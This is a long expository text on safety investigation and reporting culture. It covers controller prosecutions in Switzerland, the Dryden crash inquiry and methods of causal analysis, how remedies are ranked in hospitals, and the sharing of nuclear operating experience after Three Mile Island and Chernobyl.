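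The district court acquitted Hummel in 2016 and recommended that the airport and Skyguide improve their systems. The prosecution appealed, and in December 2018 a higher court found him guilty of negligence. Switzerland's Federal Court overturned that verdict in October 2019, mainly because it assessed the danger differently. Hummel did not return to the tower as a fully qualified controller until the end of 2021, more than ten years after the event. Meanwhile, the airport and Skyguide had made 21 changes. They suspended the use of crossing runways for years, moved most calibration flights to the night, and planned for an extra controller at busy times.

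Another controller lost his case after a Ryanair jet and a TAP Air Portugal jet came too close to each other southeast of Zurich on 12 April 2013. The federal prosecutor imposed a penalty of 20,000 francs, and the controller challenged it in court. The judge questioned the head of the investigation agency's aviation branch about technical points in the agency's report, then convicted the controller. In June 2019 the Federal Court reduced the fine but upheld the conviction and a two-year probationary period.

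Hummel and Baumgartner give no figures for controllers' reports before and after these cases. FlightGlobal argues that fear of prosecution suppresses reports, and the fall in Danish pilots' reports after 1997 makes that plausible. But those pilots were reacting to journalists, so applying the same percentage to Swiss controllers would be a guess.

### Whether professionals should be exempt

After the second Zurich controller's conviction, the international controllers' federation, the European Cockpit Association (which represents pilots) and an association of air traffic control companies wrote to the Swiss ministers of justice and transport to ask that Switzerland adopt the EU rules. Their basic argument resembles Marx's, that punishing honest errors loses information without preventing such errors.

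The argument for prosecution begins with equality before the law. The Swiss offence of negligently endangering public traffic applies on roads, on water and in the air. If a bus driver can be prosecuted for a moment's inattention that endangers passengers, it isn't obvious why a controller should be exempt, particularly when one mistake can endanger hundreds of people. Even the Danish government, which accepted immunity for people who report, refused a request from the controllers' association to extend it to all inadvertent errors outside the reporting duty. The minister objected that this would give general impunity to anyone who had not acted intentionally or with gross negligence.

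Bereaved families have a different interest. A safety investigation explains what happened but does not hold anybody responsible, and for some families a trial is the only public proceeding that does. Kaloyev said he had gone to Nielsen's house for an apology. Nothing excuses the killing, but his complaint about the lack of an apology is close to what Dekker's restorative approach is meant to address.

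The two sides are partly arguing about different protections. A rule against using reports in court protects information that the authorities would otherwise never have had. Such a rule would have done little for Hummel, because journalists were asking Skyguide for interviews before anyone had filed the internal incident report. The Danish immunity might not have helped him either, since two aircraft accelerating towards the same crossing point would probably count as a concrete danger. Only a change in the criminal law, or a prosecutor's decision not to proceed, would have spared him. The case for such a change depends on the claim that other controllers would report less after seeing him in court, not on the loss of that one report. The Swiss evidence for that claim is thin.

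Some prosecutors have looked for alternatives to prosecution. EUROCONTROL describes one who let private pilots discuss what had happened with the others involved instead of facing prosecution. One pilot later gave a presentation to his peers. Another had wanted the colleague who caused an incident to be fined, but after the discussion considered the matter resolved among the pilots. The pilots spoke well of the process, though the alternative was a criminal case. A frank conversation could also repair most of the harm in these incidents, which it could not do after a collision that killed 71 people.

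In Switzerland, aviation organisations have formed a Just Culture Platform to press for new legislation. Parliament asked the government to consider protecting honest mistakes in medicine, nuclear power and public transport as well. In December 2022 the government preferred rules for individual industries, which left the aviation industry to seek its own change in the law.

### Air India Flight 171

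On 12 June 2025, Air India Flight 171, a Boeing 787 bound for London, crashed moments after taking off from Ahmedabad, killing 241 of the 242 people aboard and 19 on the ground. A month later, India's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau published a preliminary report. According to the report, the fuel switches for the two engines had moved to cut-off about one second apart. One pilot asked the other why he had cut off the fuel, and the other replied that he had not. The investigators paraphrased this exchange and did not identify the speakers.

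Within days the Wall Street Journal reported that US officials' early assessment pointed to the captain, Sumeet Sabharwal. The Federation of Indian Pilots objected and sent the newspaper a legal notice. Jennifer Homendy, who chaired the NTSB, called such reports premature and speculative. In September 2025 the families of four passengers filed suit in a US court against Boeing and Honeywell, which made the switches. The suit gave them a direct interest in evidence that the aircraft was at fault rather than the crew.

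It is hard to protect a cockpit recording while releasing part of it. The one paraphrased exchange that was released gave the public enough information to accuse a pilot but not enough to check the accusation. Full secrecy would have left the families waiting for an explanation, while a full transcript would have exposed the last words of two men who could not respond.

Pilots' organisations usually want to keep courts away from safety investigations. In this case, however, the Federation of Indian Pilots joined Sabharwal's father in asking India's Supreme Court for an independent inquiry under a retired judge, because they did not trust the official investigation. In November 2025 one of the court's judges told the father that nobody could blame his son. Rules against disclosure cannot resolve the petitioners' distrust of the investigators.

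## Investigating causes and choosing remedies

Distrust of official investigators also shaped Canada's inquiry into the crash of Air Ontario Flight 1363 at Dryden, Ontario, on 10 March 1989. The Canadian Aviation Safety Board had lost public confidence over its disputed investigation of a 1985 crash at Gander, Newfoundland. Within three weeks of the Dryden crash, the government set up a separate inquiry under a judge, Virgil Moshansky. In *Final Report*, Moshansky (1992) names restoring public confidence as one of his aims. He borrowed several of the board's investigators, but unlike them he could hold public hearings with the powers of a commission of inquiry.

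The aircraft, a Fokker F-28 with 69 people aboard, took off with wet snow on its wings, which disturbs the airflow and reduces lift. It hit trees and came down about a kilometre beyond the runway, killing 24 people, including both pilots. Captain George Morwood almost certainly knew there was snow on the wings. Moshansky wanted to know why Morwood took off anyway and what should have stopped him. The inquiry made 191 recommendations, according to Transport Canada's *Final response to the Commission of Inquiry into the Air Ontario Crash* (1995).

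### Gathering the evidence

Investigators first secure whatever could disappear, such as wreckage, recordings, maintenance records and fresh memories. At Dryden, fire had ruined both flight recorders, so they worked from the wreckage, eyewitnesses and a computer reconstruction of the takeoff. About an hour after the crash, Sonia Hartwick, the only surviving crew member, described the wings by telephone to an Air Ontario manager, who taped the call without her knowledge. According to Moshansky, his staff learned of the tape by chance five months later. It was consistent with her testimony, so later discussion of the crash had probably not altered her memory.

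The next step is a timeline, built from radio calls, weather reports, paperwork and testimony:

- **About 06:40, Winnipeg:** The crew finds that the auxiliary power unit (APU), a small engine that provides the power to start the main ones, is not working.
- **07:49:** The flight leaves late, after Morwood has had the aircraft de-iced. It later waits about 20 minutes at Dryden for the weather at Thunder Bay to improve.
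- **Thunder Bay:** The airline adds passengers after refuelling, which makes the aircraft too heavy. Pumping out fuel takes another 35 minutes.
- **11:39, Dryden again:** The flight arrives about an hour late. Ground staff refuel it with one engine running and the passengers aboard. Snow begins to fall.
- **12:00:** The first officer, Keith Mills, tells a radio operator that the snow looks like becoming heavy.
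- **12:09:** After waiting about three minutes for a small aircraft to land, the crew reports that it is about to take off.

The order matters because snow kept building up after the aircraft left the terminal, so ground staff had seen less of it than passengers could see from their windows a few minutes later.

Interviews add accounts of what people saw, believed and intended. A good interviewer explains who will see the account, lets the witness tell it without interruption, and then asks questions that don't suggest the answers. Moshansky found that some of the safety board's investigators put their own opinions to witnesses, and his staff had to interview many people again. The pilots' union objected to tape recorders, so staff took down many pilots' answers by hand. Moshansky thought recording protected both witnesses and investigators, and he wanted the law to require it.

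Moshansky was also less enthusiastic about confidentiality than the designers of ASRS. He supported it for voluntary safety reports, but thought accident witnesses might stretch their recollections if they knew nobody would challenge them. After the crash, Air Ontario's safety officer had interviewed five F-28 pilots in confidence. When Moshansky demanded the notes, the airline and the union argued that disclosure would discourage future reports. The dispute ended in May 1990, when the pilots waived any privilege and agreed to testify.

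To limit hindsight bias, investigators must then separate what the crew knew from what the inquiry learned later. The aircraft had landed at Dryden in good visibility. The latest forecast mentioned light freezing rain, but Air Ontario's dispatchers had not passed it on, and nobody could establish whether the pilots had seen it. The inquiry found that the fuel had become so cold in flight that it chilled the wings and froze wet snow to them from below, an effect called cold soaking. Morwood could see large flakes that were not settling on the tarmac. Moshansky concluded that Morwood had probably expected the snow to blow off during takeoff.

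### From the captain to the regulator

Carelessness is a poor explanation for Morwood's decision. He had ordered de-icing that morning. On an earlier flight he had insisted on returning to the gate for de-icing, even though a government inspector on board remarked that the snow looked dry and was blowing off the wings.

At Dryden, the broken APU made de-icing much more disruptive. Air Ontario did not allow crews to de-ice an F-28 with a main engine running. If Morwood had shut both engines down, he could not have restarted them, because Dryden had no suitable ground equipment. The aircraft would have been stuck until somebody flew the equipment in, and many of his passengers had connections to catch. He asked a member of the ground staff about de-icing but did not order it. The inquiry could not establish how well he knew the airline's policy.

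Air Ontario had recently merged with another small airline and had never operated jets. Air Canada, which owned 75% of it, would not send a jet with a broken APU to an airport without starting equipment, but Air Ontario would. Air Ontario's chief executive, William Deluce, testified that this was safe and that the airline accepted only a commercial risk. Moshansky replied that this was true only if pilots clearly understood that the company would tolerate a stranded aircraft.

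Some Air Ontario pilots noted defects on loose paper for the next crew instead of in the logbook, because a logbook entry could ground the aircraft. When one crew did log a long list of defects, the chief pilot threatened to suspend them.

Transport Canada, the regulator, prohibited takeoff when snow or ice "may adversely affect the safety of the flight", which left the decision to the captain. It had planned to audit the airline in February 1988 but postponed the part on flight operations until November. That part of the audit did not cover the F-28 jet operation, although starting jet service was the biggest change the airline had made.

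Other people could have warned the pilots. Two airline captains travelling as passengers were worried about the wings but said nothing. Another passenger mentioned them to a flight attendant, who did not tell the pilots. Air Ontario's training had stressed the pilots' competence and had not encouraged cabin crew to question them.

Moshansky held Morwood responsible for the decision but concluded that the air transportation system had failed him. Because there was no cockpit recording, Moshansky had to infer what Morwood was thinking, and he acknowledged that he could not weigh each influence separately. David Adams, who led the human factors work, thought that three of the four crew members were probably slightly tired, but could not connect this to the crash. The report says that no psychological factor was found to have affected the crew's performance, which is hard to reconcile with its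 statements that the day's events frustrated them and that frustration can lead to hasty decisions.

### Four ways to analyse the same crash

The simplest method, **five whys**, comes from Japanese manufacturing. The analyst asks why an event happened, then why that cause arose, and so on for about five steps. For the Dryden crash, the result depends on how the analyst answers the second question.

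| Step | If de-icing was impractical | If the captain misjudged the snow |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The aircraft crashed because its wings were contaminated | The same |
| 2 | Nobody de-iced them because that meant stopping the engines | The captain thought the snow would blow off |
| 3 | Nothing at Dryden could restart the engines | He did not know enough about cold soaking |
| 4 | Dispatchers had sent the aircraft there with a broken APU | The airline had taught him too little about it |
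| 5 | Managers accepted the risk of a stranded aircraft | Transport Canada did not require the training |

Both chains get beyond the pilot in a few minutes, which is why the method is popular. But one ends with the airline and the other with the regulator, and neither includes the worried passengers. The analyst has to choose one answer at each step, so the analysis leaves out everything that followed from the others.

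**Barrier analysis** would include the passengers. The analyst identifies the hazard, lists every defence between it and the people at risk, and checks whether each was missing, failed or went unused. At Dryden the defences included the takeoff rule, the dispatchers, de-icing, the cabin crew and the regulator's audit. The method gives a useful list of places to intervene, but it does not explain why so many defences were weak on the same day. Pressure to keep to the schedule probably affected the dispatchers, the captain and the pilots who kept defects out of the logbook, so adding another defence subject to the same pressure might achieve little.

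**HFACS**, the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, turns Reason's Swiss cheese model into a set of categories at four levels. Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann developed it for US military aviation about a decade after Dryden.

- *Unsafe acts* would include Morwood's decision to take off.
- *Preconditions* would include the delays, the weather and both pilots' inexperience on the F-28, which each had flown for fewer than 100 hours.
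- *Unsafe supervision* would include pairing two pilots who were so new to the aircraft.
- *Organisational influences* would include the merger, the turnover of managers and the weak safety programme.

HFACS is useful for comparing incidents. An airline that has coded 50 incidents can count how often it paired inexperienced pilots, a pattern that would be hard to see in separate narratives. But the original scheme has no level above the organisation for regulators such as Transport Canada. It also needs detailed reports. Kwok, Mah and Pang (2020), in *Our first review*, tried HFACS on investigations from Hong Kong's public hospitals and chose another scheme because some of the reports described causes too vaguely to classify.

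Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats accidents as problems of control rather than as chains of failures. In her model, **STAMP** (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), regulators, managers and operators each place limits on the level below and rely on feedback to know whether those limits are holding. An accident can happen when this control is inadequate, even if every component works as designed. **CAST** (Causal Analysis based on System Theory) is her procedure for applying the model to an accident. The analyst states the limit that should have held, identifies who was responsible for enforcing it, and asks why each person's actions made sense to them at the time. For Dryden, the limit is that no aircraft takes off with contaminated wings.

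| Who | What they controlled | What they did not know |
|---|---|---|
| Transport Canada | Rules, approvals and audits | How the airline operated its F-28s |
| Air Ontario's managers | Policies on defects, dispatch and de-icing | Defects that pilots kept out of the logbook |
| Dispatchers | Where the aircraft went, and with what faults | That freezing rain was forecast at Dryden |
| Captain | Whether to de-ice and take off | That ice might be forming under the snow |

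Each of them lacked information they needed, and the airline's managers had helped to cause their own lack of it. A chief pilot who threatens a crew for recording defects can expect fewer defects to be recorded, even though the aircraft is in no better condition. A barrier analysis could list poor defect reporting as a failed defence without showing that it also misled the people responsible for the other defences.

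CAST is also the most demanding of the four methods. Moshansky had subpoenas, expert witnesses and three years, whereas an airline investigating a near miss may have two people and a month. The analyst must also decide how far up to trace the causes, because CAST has no rule for where to stop. Moshansky devoted chapters to airline deregulation and cuts in government spending, and an analyst could continue to the politicians who chose those policies. For a minor event, five whys may be good enough, provided the analyst follows more than one chain of causes.

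### Why one root cause is too few

Root cause analysis is a family of methods. *Root causes and fields of action to address unplanned hospitalisation*, a study of long-term care, describes four common steps: collect data, chart the causal factors, identify the root causes and recommend changes. It assumes that a serious event has several causes, but a form with one box for "root cause" encourages investigators to name only one.

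Moshansky gave four examples of changes that might each have prevented the crash: better control of dispatch, stricter rules and training on contamination, training in crew teamwork, and training that encouraged cabin and ground staff to speak up. If he was right, none of these missing safeguards was more of a root cause than the others, so singling one out is partly a decision about who should have to change.

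Where an investigation stops often depends on who is investigating. An airline can easily stop at training, because it controls training, while an outside inquiry can continue to the regulator. The investigator's model of how accidents happen also matters, as critics of the Swiss cheese diagram have warned. Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel examined eight investigation manuals and named their paper after the problem, "What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find".

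Every investigation still has to stop somewhere, and a practical place is the point where someone can make a change that would probably prevent similar events. Several branches can lead to such a point, and the report should name them all. It should also say why the investigator left others out, as Adams did with fatigue. Otherwise a broad inquiry can turn into a list of everything that was wrong with the organisation, whether or not it contributed to the accident.

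### Strong and weak remedies

Safety engineers rank remedies by how much each one depends on people remembering to do the right thing. The ranking began in industrial safety, and hospitals often use a version from the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Applying the general idea to Dryden gives the following order.

| Kind of remedy | Example |
|---|---|
| Remove the hazard | Skip the stop at Dryden when the APU is broken and freezing weather is forecast |
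| Add an engineered barrier | Install equipment at Dryden that can restart an F-28 |
| Add a check or reduce the workload | Have a flight attendant report snow on the wings to the captain before takeoff |
| Retrain or remind people | Teach pilots about cold soaking |

Hospitals mostly choose remedies near the bottom of the ranking. Lea, Lawton and colleagues reviewed 11 studies covering 2,818 investigations in 171 hospitals in *Exploring the “Black Box” of Recommendation Generation* (2023). They could sort the recommendations from ten of the studies.

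| Class | Typical remedies | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Standard equipment, changes to buildings, devices that prevent a wrong action | 223 | 4.9% |
| Medium | Checklists, software changes, revised policies, more staff | 919 | 20.1% |
| Weak | Training, new policies, warnings, double checks | 2,120 | 46.3% |
| Outside the ranking | Vague proposals, changes of routine, further study | 1,317 | 28.8% |

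Without the last row, about 7% of the remedies were strong and 65% were weak. Training accounted for 1,257 recommendations. An earlier systematic review by Card, Ward and Clarkson, which Lea and colleagues cite, classed 80% as weak. *Improvement proposals and actions in medication error reports* also found that most proposals were weak or vague, or lacked a specific action.

The pooled figures do not test root cause analysis alone, because two-thirds of the 2,818 investigations came from two studies whose hospitals used no specific method. Of those, 1,316 were at a single hospital in Brazil. The larger studies of root cause analysis covered 302 incidents at one American medical centre, 227 in 36 Australian hospitals and 214 in 43 Hong Kong hospitals. The pattern in the pooled figures does not depend on the Brazilian hospital, because the Australian study, by Hibbert and colleagues, also found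 that few recommendations were strong and that the most common kinds were training and changes to policies or paperwork.

One reason may be that investigators have far more guidance on finding causes than on choosing remedies. None of the 11 studies described a specific method for choosing remedies based on the causes found. Hospital staff may also recommend remedies they can arrange themselves, and a training session is easier to arrange than a redesigned infusion pump.

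A remedy ranked as weak may still be useful, however, and Lea and colleagues found little evidence that the rankings predict results. Moshansky's most urgent proposal was a "clean wing" rule, which would forbid takeoff with any contamination instead of leaving the captain to judge how much was safe. This policy change would rank no higher than medium on the hospital scale, but it removed the judgement that Morwood had got wrong. An engineered remedy can also fail, for instance if nobody maintains the starting equipment at Dryden. The ranking is best used to make investigators explain why they chose training when something less dependent on memory was available.

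In 2015 the US National Patient Safety Foundation proposed a reform called RCA2, or "root cause analysis and actions". It advises hospitals to choose which events to investigate, including near misses, by risk rather than only by the harm done. A small team should normally finish the investigation within 30 to 45 days and propose at least one strong or intermediate action. Each action needs a named person responsible, a deadline and a measure of whether it worked. Senior leaders must approve each proposed action or explain why they reject it.

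RCA2 addresses the right weaknesses, but hospitals have little data to show whether it prevents repeat incidents. None of the 11 studies reported fully on whether incidents recurred. In one, local managers rated about 84% of the actions they had carried out as making things better or much better, but they were judging their own work. In another, similar incidents recurred despite several investigations. Counts of later incidents also depend on how willing staff are to report them.

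### Making remedies stick

Moshansky proposed the clean wing rule in an interim report in November 1989, before the worst of the next winter, and Transport Canada changed its order. Many of his other recommendations required new training, staff or legislation. The department set up a project to consider all 191 and published its final response in 1995, six years after the crash. It promised "serious consideration" of each one, which is a weaker commitment than carrying it out.

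Moshansky had seen how long safety changes could be delayed without follow-up. In January 1986 the safety board warned Transport Canada that heavy carry-on bags could injure people and obstruct evacuations. Officials drafted new rules that year but did not adopt them. The board's successor made four formal recommendations in July 1990, based on more than 60 incident reports, and the minister had 90 days to reply. By June 1991 the rules had still not changed, which Moshansky attributed largely to lobbying by the airlines' association.

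He concluded that a deadline for replying was not enough. He wanted the minister to commit to a completion date for each recommendation the minister accepted, and to publish written reasons for rejecting or changing any recommendation. The safety board would follow up and demand an explanation if nothing happened.

US law gives the Secretary of Transportation 90 days to answer each NTSB recommendation in writing, according to govinfo's *Secretary of Transportation’s responses to safety recommendations*. The answer must say whether the Secretary will adopt all, part or none of the recommendation, with a timetable for what the Secretary accepts and reasons for what the Secretary refuses, according to PolicyRisk's *Secretary of Transportation’s Responses to Safety Recommendations* (2026). The Department of Transportation's *DOT Order 2000.2* (2026) shortens the limit to 30 days for urgent recommendations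 and requires regular progress reports.

The NTSB then tracks responses to its recommendations. In *Responding to our Safety Recommendations*, it asks recipients to report progress at least once a year and says it will consider alternatives that meet the same safety objective. It marks each recommendation open or closed, and usually rates the response acceptable or unacceptable. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendations* says closing a recommendation usually takes several years, and provides a public database. Nuclear plants track their own repairs through corrective action programmes.

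A recommendation can be closed while the hazard remains. NTSB's *Status Explanation* defines the successful closure categories by the recipient's report that it has completed the action, so somebody still has to check whether the action worked. For the clean wing rule, an airline could count the pilots who had attended a course, but it would learn more by sending inspectors to look at wings just before takeoff on snowy days.

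A recommendation also binds nobody beyond the organisation that receives it. In his second interim report, in 1990, Moshansky called for de-icing closer to the runway, so that aircraft would have less time to gather fresh ice. In March 1992, ground crews at LaGuardia Airport in New York de-iced a USAir F-28, but ice formed on its wings again while it waited in a queue. It crashed on takeoff, killing 27 people.

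## How nuclear plants share operating experience

The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the best known in American nuclear power, also followed a warning that never reached the people who needed it. On 24 September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio. The valve sits on top of the pressuriser, a tank that keeps the reactor's cooling water under enough pressure to stop it boiling. Water and steam escaped, the pressure fell, and emergency pumps started automatically to replace the lost water. But steam forming elsewhere in the system pushed water up into the pressuriser, and the level there rose. The operators had learned that a high level in the pressuriser meant the whole system was full, so they stopped the pumps while the reactor was still losing water. After about 20 minutes they realised that the valve was stuck open, and they closed a second valve behind it.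 The reactor had been running at only 9% of full power and was not damaged.

On 28 March 1979 a similar valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, on a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. This reactor had been running close to full power. A light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve was shut. They too trusted the pressuriser level and cut back the emergency pumps. More than two hours passed before anyone closed the second valve, and about half the core melted.

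### Warnings that stayed where they were

A presidential commission led by John Kemeny reported on the accident in October 1979, and a separate inquiry for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), led by Mitchell Rogovin, reported in January 1980. Together they found that several people had understood the danger beforehand.

- At Babcock & Wilcox, an engineer named Bert Dunn wrote in February 1978 that the Davis-Besse event could well have damaged the core if it had happened at full power. He wanted the company to give operators new instructions about the pumps. It had still not sent them when the Three Mile Island accident happened.
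- At the Tennessee Valley Authority, another utility, Carlyle Michelson had worked out how the pressuriser level could mislead operators. His analysis reached both Babcock & Wilcox and the NRC.
- At the NRC, a staff member pointed out in January 1978 that operators might stop the pumps by mistake. The agency did not warn the plants.

Rogovin's inquiry also described a valve that stuck at the Beznau plant in Switzerland in 1974. The NRC had not known about this incident before the Three Mile Island accident.

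Dunn and Michelson wrote down what they knew and sent it to people who could have acted, so fear of punishment explains little of what happened. Nobody had the job of turning one plant's experience into an instruction for the others, and the same was true in aviation of the United crew's warning before the TWA crash in 1974. Finlayson and Ims draw the same parallel and compare the accident's effect on the NRC with the TWA crash's effect on the FAA.

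### Event reports to the regulator

American plants already had to send the NRC "licensee event reports" on certain faults and mishaps, so the larger gap was in analysing them. After the accident the NRC set up an office to study operating data and made Michelson its first director. It also rewrote the reporting rules. Since 1984 a plant has had to telephone the NRC within hours of the most serious events and send a written report on a longer list of events, including shutdowns required by its licence and conditions that could disable a safety system. The written report was first due within 30 days and is now due within 60. It is public and has to give the causes, including any human error, and the plant's corrective actions.

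In the early 1980s plants reported 300 to 400 events a month, and Finlayson estimated that between a third and a half of them involved human factors or operating procedures. The descriptions were usually too short to show why someone had made an error. The rewritten rules asked for a fuller narrative but covered fewer events, and Finlayson and Ims expected little improvement. An event that an operator caught early might not meet the reporting threshold. The company also wrote the report itself, knowing that the NRC could fine the company and that newspapers could quote the report.

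### INPO and the pressure of peers

The Kemeny commission told the industry to set its own standards of excellence and to study operating experience from every plant. Utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in Atlanta in 1979, and every company running a US nuclear plant joined.

INPO's staff read the public event reports, along with others that plants send in confidence, and warn all members about those that could matter at other plants. The most serious warnings come with recommendations that each plant has to address. Had such a system existed in 1977, someone would have had to decide whether the Davis-Besse event mattered to other plants.

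INPO also evaluates each plant about every two years. A team of its own staff and experts on loan from other utilities spends about two weeks watching people work, interviewing them and checking whether the plant acted on earlier recommendations. INPO then gives the utility's chief executive a frank report and an overall grade, but publishes neither.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) cannot fine a utility or close a plant. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees explained why utilities listened to it anyway. Another accident anywhere could turn the public and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission against every plant, so each chief executive had a reason to care about the worst performer. At an annual meeting, INPO's president showed the chief executives how each company's plants had scored. Executives found a low grade harder to ignore in front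 of their peers than a critical report on their desks. Utilities also have a financial reason to listen, because their mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, requires INPO membership and considers the grades when it sets premiums.

Rees's most telling case is Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant whose managers had done little about years of criticism from INPO. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president, Zack Pate, then sent the utility a scathing assessment of its management, and within months its two top executives had left. Peer pressure could help to remove a utility's leaders, but in this case only after the regulator had shut down the plant. Rees thought that INPO's influence depended on the NRC's backing.

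### A plan to copy the aviation system

Neither channel protected an operator who wanted to report his own mistake. Engineers later wrote sample reports to test a new system, and one of them shows the kind of event that could go unreported. A shift supervisor finds the switch for an oil pump locked in the off position. An emergency cooling system cannot start without that pump. He assumes that nobody else has noticed, corrects the switch and walks on. A control room operator works out that the cooling system has probably been out of action since a test the day before, but he says nothing because he doesn't want to get his supervisor and the others into trouble.

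In 1982 the NRC asked the Aerospace Corporation, a research contractor, whether nuclear plants could have their own version of ASRS, the confidential reporting system that NASA runs for aviation. The proposed system was called the Nuclear Power Safety Reporting System. The agency wanted such reports because its analysts needed estimates of how often people make particular errors to calculate the risk of accidents, and many of their figures came from other industries or from expert judgement.

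Finlayson and Ims considered three places for the reporting system. Adding it to the NRC's event reports would have been simplest, but workers would probably have been as wary of the NRC as pilots had been of the FAA in 1975. INPO was developing its own reports on human error, but each one would pass up through the plant's managers, who would all have a reason to soften it. INPO also offered the person who wrote the report neither anonymity nor immunity. Finlayson and Ims therefore recommended a new system under an independent body.

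They also identified two differences from aviation that made ASRS hard to copy. The FAA takes action against individual pilots, while the NRC usually acts against the utility and rarely against its staff. A promise of immunity from the NRC is therefore worth less to a reactor operator than the FAA's waiver is to a pilot. The operator has more to fear from his employer, and the NRC's promise would not bind the employer.

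The second difference was the size of the industry. With tens of thousands of flights a day, it was hard to tell who had filed an ASRS report. It was easier in nuclear power, because the United States had 75 operating plants and the same people ran the same plant day after day. Denmark later had a similar problem in aviation, and gave up on de-identified public reports because its industry was too small.

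The project ended in February 1986 with a final evaluation by Finlayson and a new co-author, R. D. Newton. They proposed a form and procedures that closely followed those of ASRS, including the strip with the reporter's name that staff would mail back to the reporter. At each plant, a worker who was not a manager would keep boxes of blank forms stocked in inconspicuous places, and analysts would telephone reporters only at home. The evaluation also contained a draft NRC policy that was more generous to employers than the FAA's.

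| | ASRS in the mid-1980s | Proposed nuclear system |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | NASA | An independent body, possibly outside government |
| Who escapes a penalty | The person who files | The person who files, with a smaller penalty for the plant |
| How often | Once in five years | Once in five years, and only plants with no fines in that time qualify |
| What the waiver excludes | Crimes, accidents and deliberate violations | Crimes, malicious violations and events that put the public at substantial risk |
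| Urgent hazards | Alert bulletins | Alerts only if the NRC has not already heard |

The smaller penalty was meant to give managers a reason to leave reporters alone. To qualify, a utility would have to show that it had trained its staff to use the system and encouraged them to report. Finlayson and Newton expected 5,000 to 7,000 reports a year, at a cost of $1.5 million to $2 million. The country had fewer than 90 plants by then, so the average plant would have filed more than one report a week. These figures were based on ASRS, so they are a guess about how nuclear workers would have behaved.

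### Objections and a trial

The evaluation drew on interviews with 18 NRC staff, 11 managers from four utilities, and 8 experienced operating staff. One of the utilities was Toledo Edison, which ran Davis-Besse.

Several managers and some NRC staff thought the system would duplicate what the NRC, INPO and the utilities already collected. The operating staff were convinced that many near misses went unreported. The managers partly supported this view when they said their own plants had recorded far more incidents than they sent to the NRC. Some plants analysed these records, but neither the records nor the analyses went to the rest of the industry. This is fairly strong evidence against the concern about duplication, though nobody had counted the near misses that workers kept from their own managers.

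Managers also worried that the system would take information away from them. Finlayson replied that they had little to lose, because workers were already reluctant to tell them about their own errors. He gave more weight to the worry that a disgruntled employee or a union might file false or trivial reports. Some ASRS staff suspected that air traffic controllers had done this before their 1981 strike to support complaints about workload, because controllers filed less than a quarter as many reports after it. But the controllers who replaced the strikers may have been too busy to write reports.

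Keeping reporters anonymous was the hardest problem. When Finlayson and Newton showed people a completed sample report, almost any detail seemed enough to give the reporter away. Plant managers thought they could recognise an event at their own plant and make a good guess at who was involved. Removing those details left little information in the report. The designers therefore planned to publish mainly trend studies that pooled at least three months of reports.

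If a report described an urgent hazard that the NRC had not already heard of, the system's manager would first urge the reporter to tell the NRC or the plant directly. If the reporter refused, the manager would negotiate with the NRC over a version of the report without names. If no safe version was possible, the manager and the NRC would decide together what to do. Someone reporting an urgent hazard therefore could not be sure in advance that the promise of anonymity would hold.

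Eight staff from Quadrex, a nuclear services company in Oklahoma, tried out the forms on simulated incidents. Most had been licensed operators. The evaluation reports the opinions of eight operating staff, who appear to be the same people. If so, the evidence that workers wanted the system comes from eight contractor employees who did not have to worry about how a plant manager would react.

Five of them acted as analysts and classified the same nine reports, each under 55 headings. All five agreed on 36% of the entries, and at least four agreed on 56%. They agreed much less often on the main influence behind each error, which they chose from 45 options. Four of them chose the same influence for only one report, and all five never did. Finlayson and Newton called the overall result reasonable for beginners and expected training to improve it, since ASRS analysts needed about six months to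 become proficient. But the NRC wanted the system in order to learn why people make errors, and the analysts often disagreed about that.

Harry Orlady, a researcher at ASRS who observed the trial, said that every objection he heard there was one he had heard many times in aviation. That is a fair reply to managers who feared for their authority, but it doesn't address the small number of plants, a problem aviation had not faced.

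### What became of the plan

The evaluation recommended that the NRC introduce the whole system as soon as it reasonably could, without more field trials. It also listed questions that only a field trial or real use could answer, such as whether the reports would be accurate and complete. Some of the managers responded that the system was voluntary, so the NRC could open it and close it again if nothing useful came of it.

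The NRC never opened the reporting system. The project's reports end with the recommendation, and the record gives no reason for the agency's decision. The agency may have declined because the design needed the utilities' active support, and many of their managers thought INPO already did the job. The difficulty of keeping reporters anonymous could also have been reason enough.

### International exchange after Chernobyl

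The Chernobyl disaster of April 1986 had a precursor too. In 1983, tests at Ignalina in Lithuania showed that inserting the control rods in a reactor of the Chernobyl type could briefly raise its power instead of lowering it. *INSAG-7* (1992), a review by an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), found that the designers had told other plants about this effect and promised restrictions, but the restrictions never appeared in the operating instructions. When operators at Chernobyl pressed the emergency shutdown button, the reactor was already in a dangerous state, and the rods probably helped set off the final power surge.

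Operators from both sides of the Cold War founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators in Moscow in May 1989. Much like INPO, it runs confidential peer reviews and a private exchange of event reports, through regional centres in Atlanta, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo. Its members answer to different regulators and have no common insurer, so the regulatory and insurance pressures that help give INPO's grades their force are weaker.

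Governments share operating experience through a separate channel. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency set up an incident reporting system after Three Mile Island, and the IAEA extended it to more countries in 1983. The two agencies now run it together. A national coordinator, often at the regulator, chooses events with lessons for other countries and sends in an analysis. The full reports are not public, but the agencies publish a summary of the main lessons every few years. Each country decides what to send, so the number of reports is a poor measure of how many events took place.

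### The dispute over INPO's secrecy

INPO's defenders argue that candour depends on secrecy. They say evaluators write bluntly about a plant's managers because they don't expect their words to be published or used in court, and utilities lend INPO staff and give evaluators access for the same reason. If INPO published its grades, a low one could affect a company's share price, and every utility would have a reason to argue over the wording. Defenders add that NRC inspectors are still allowed to read the evaluations at the plants.

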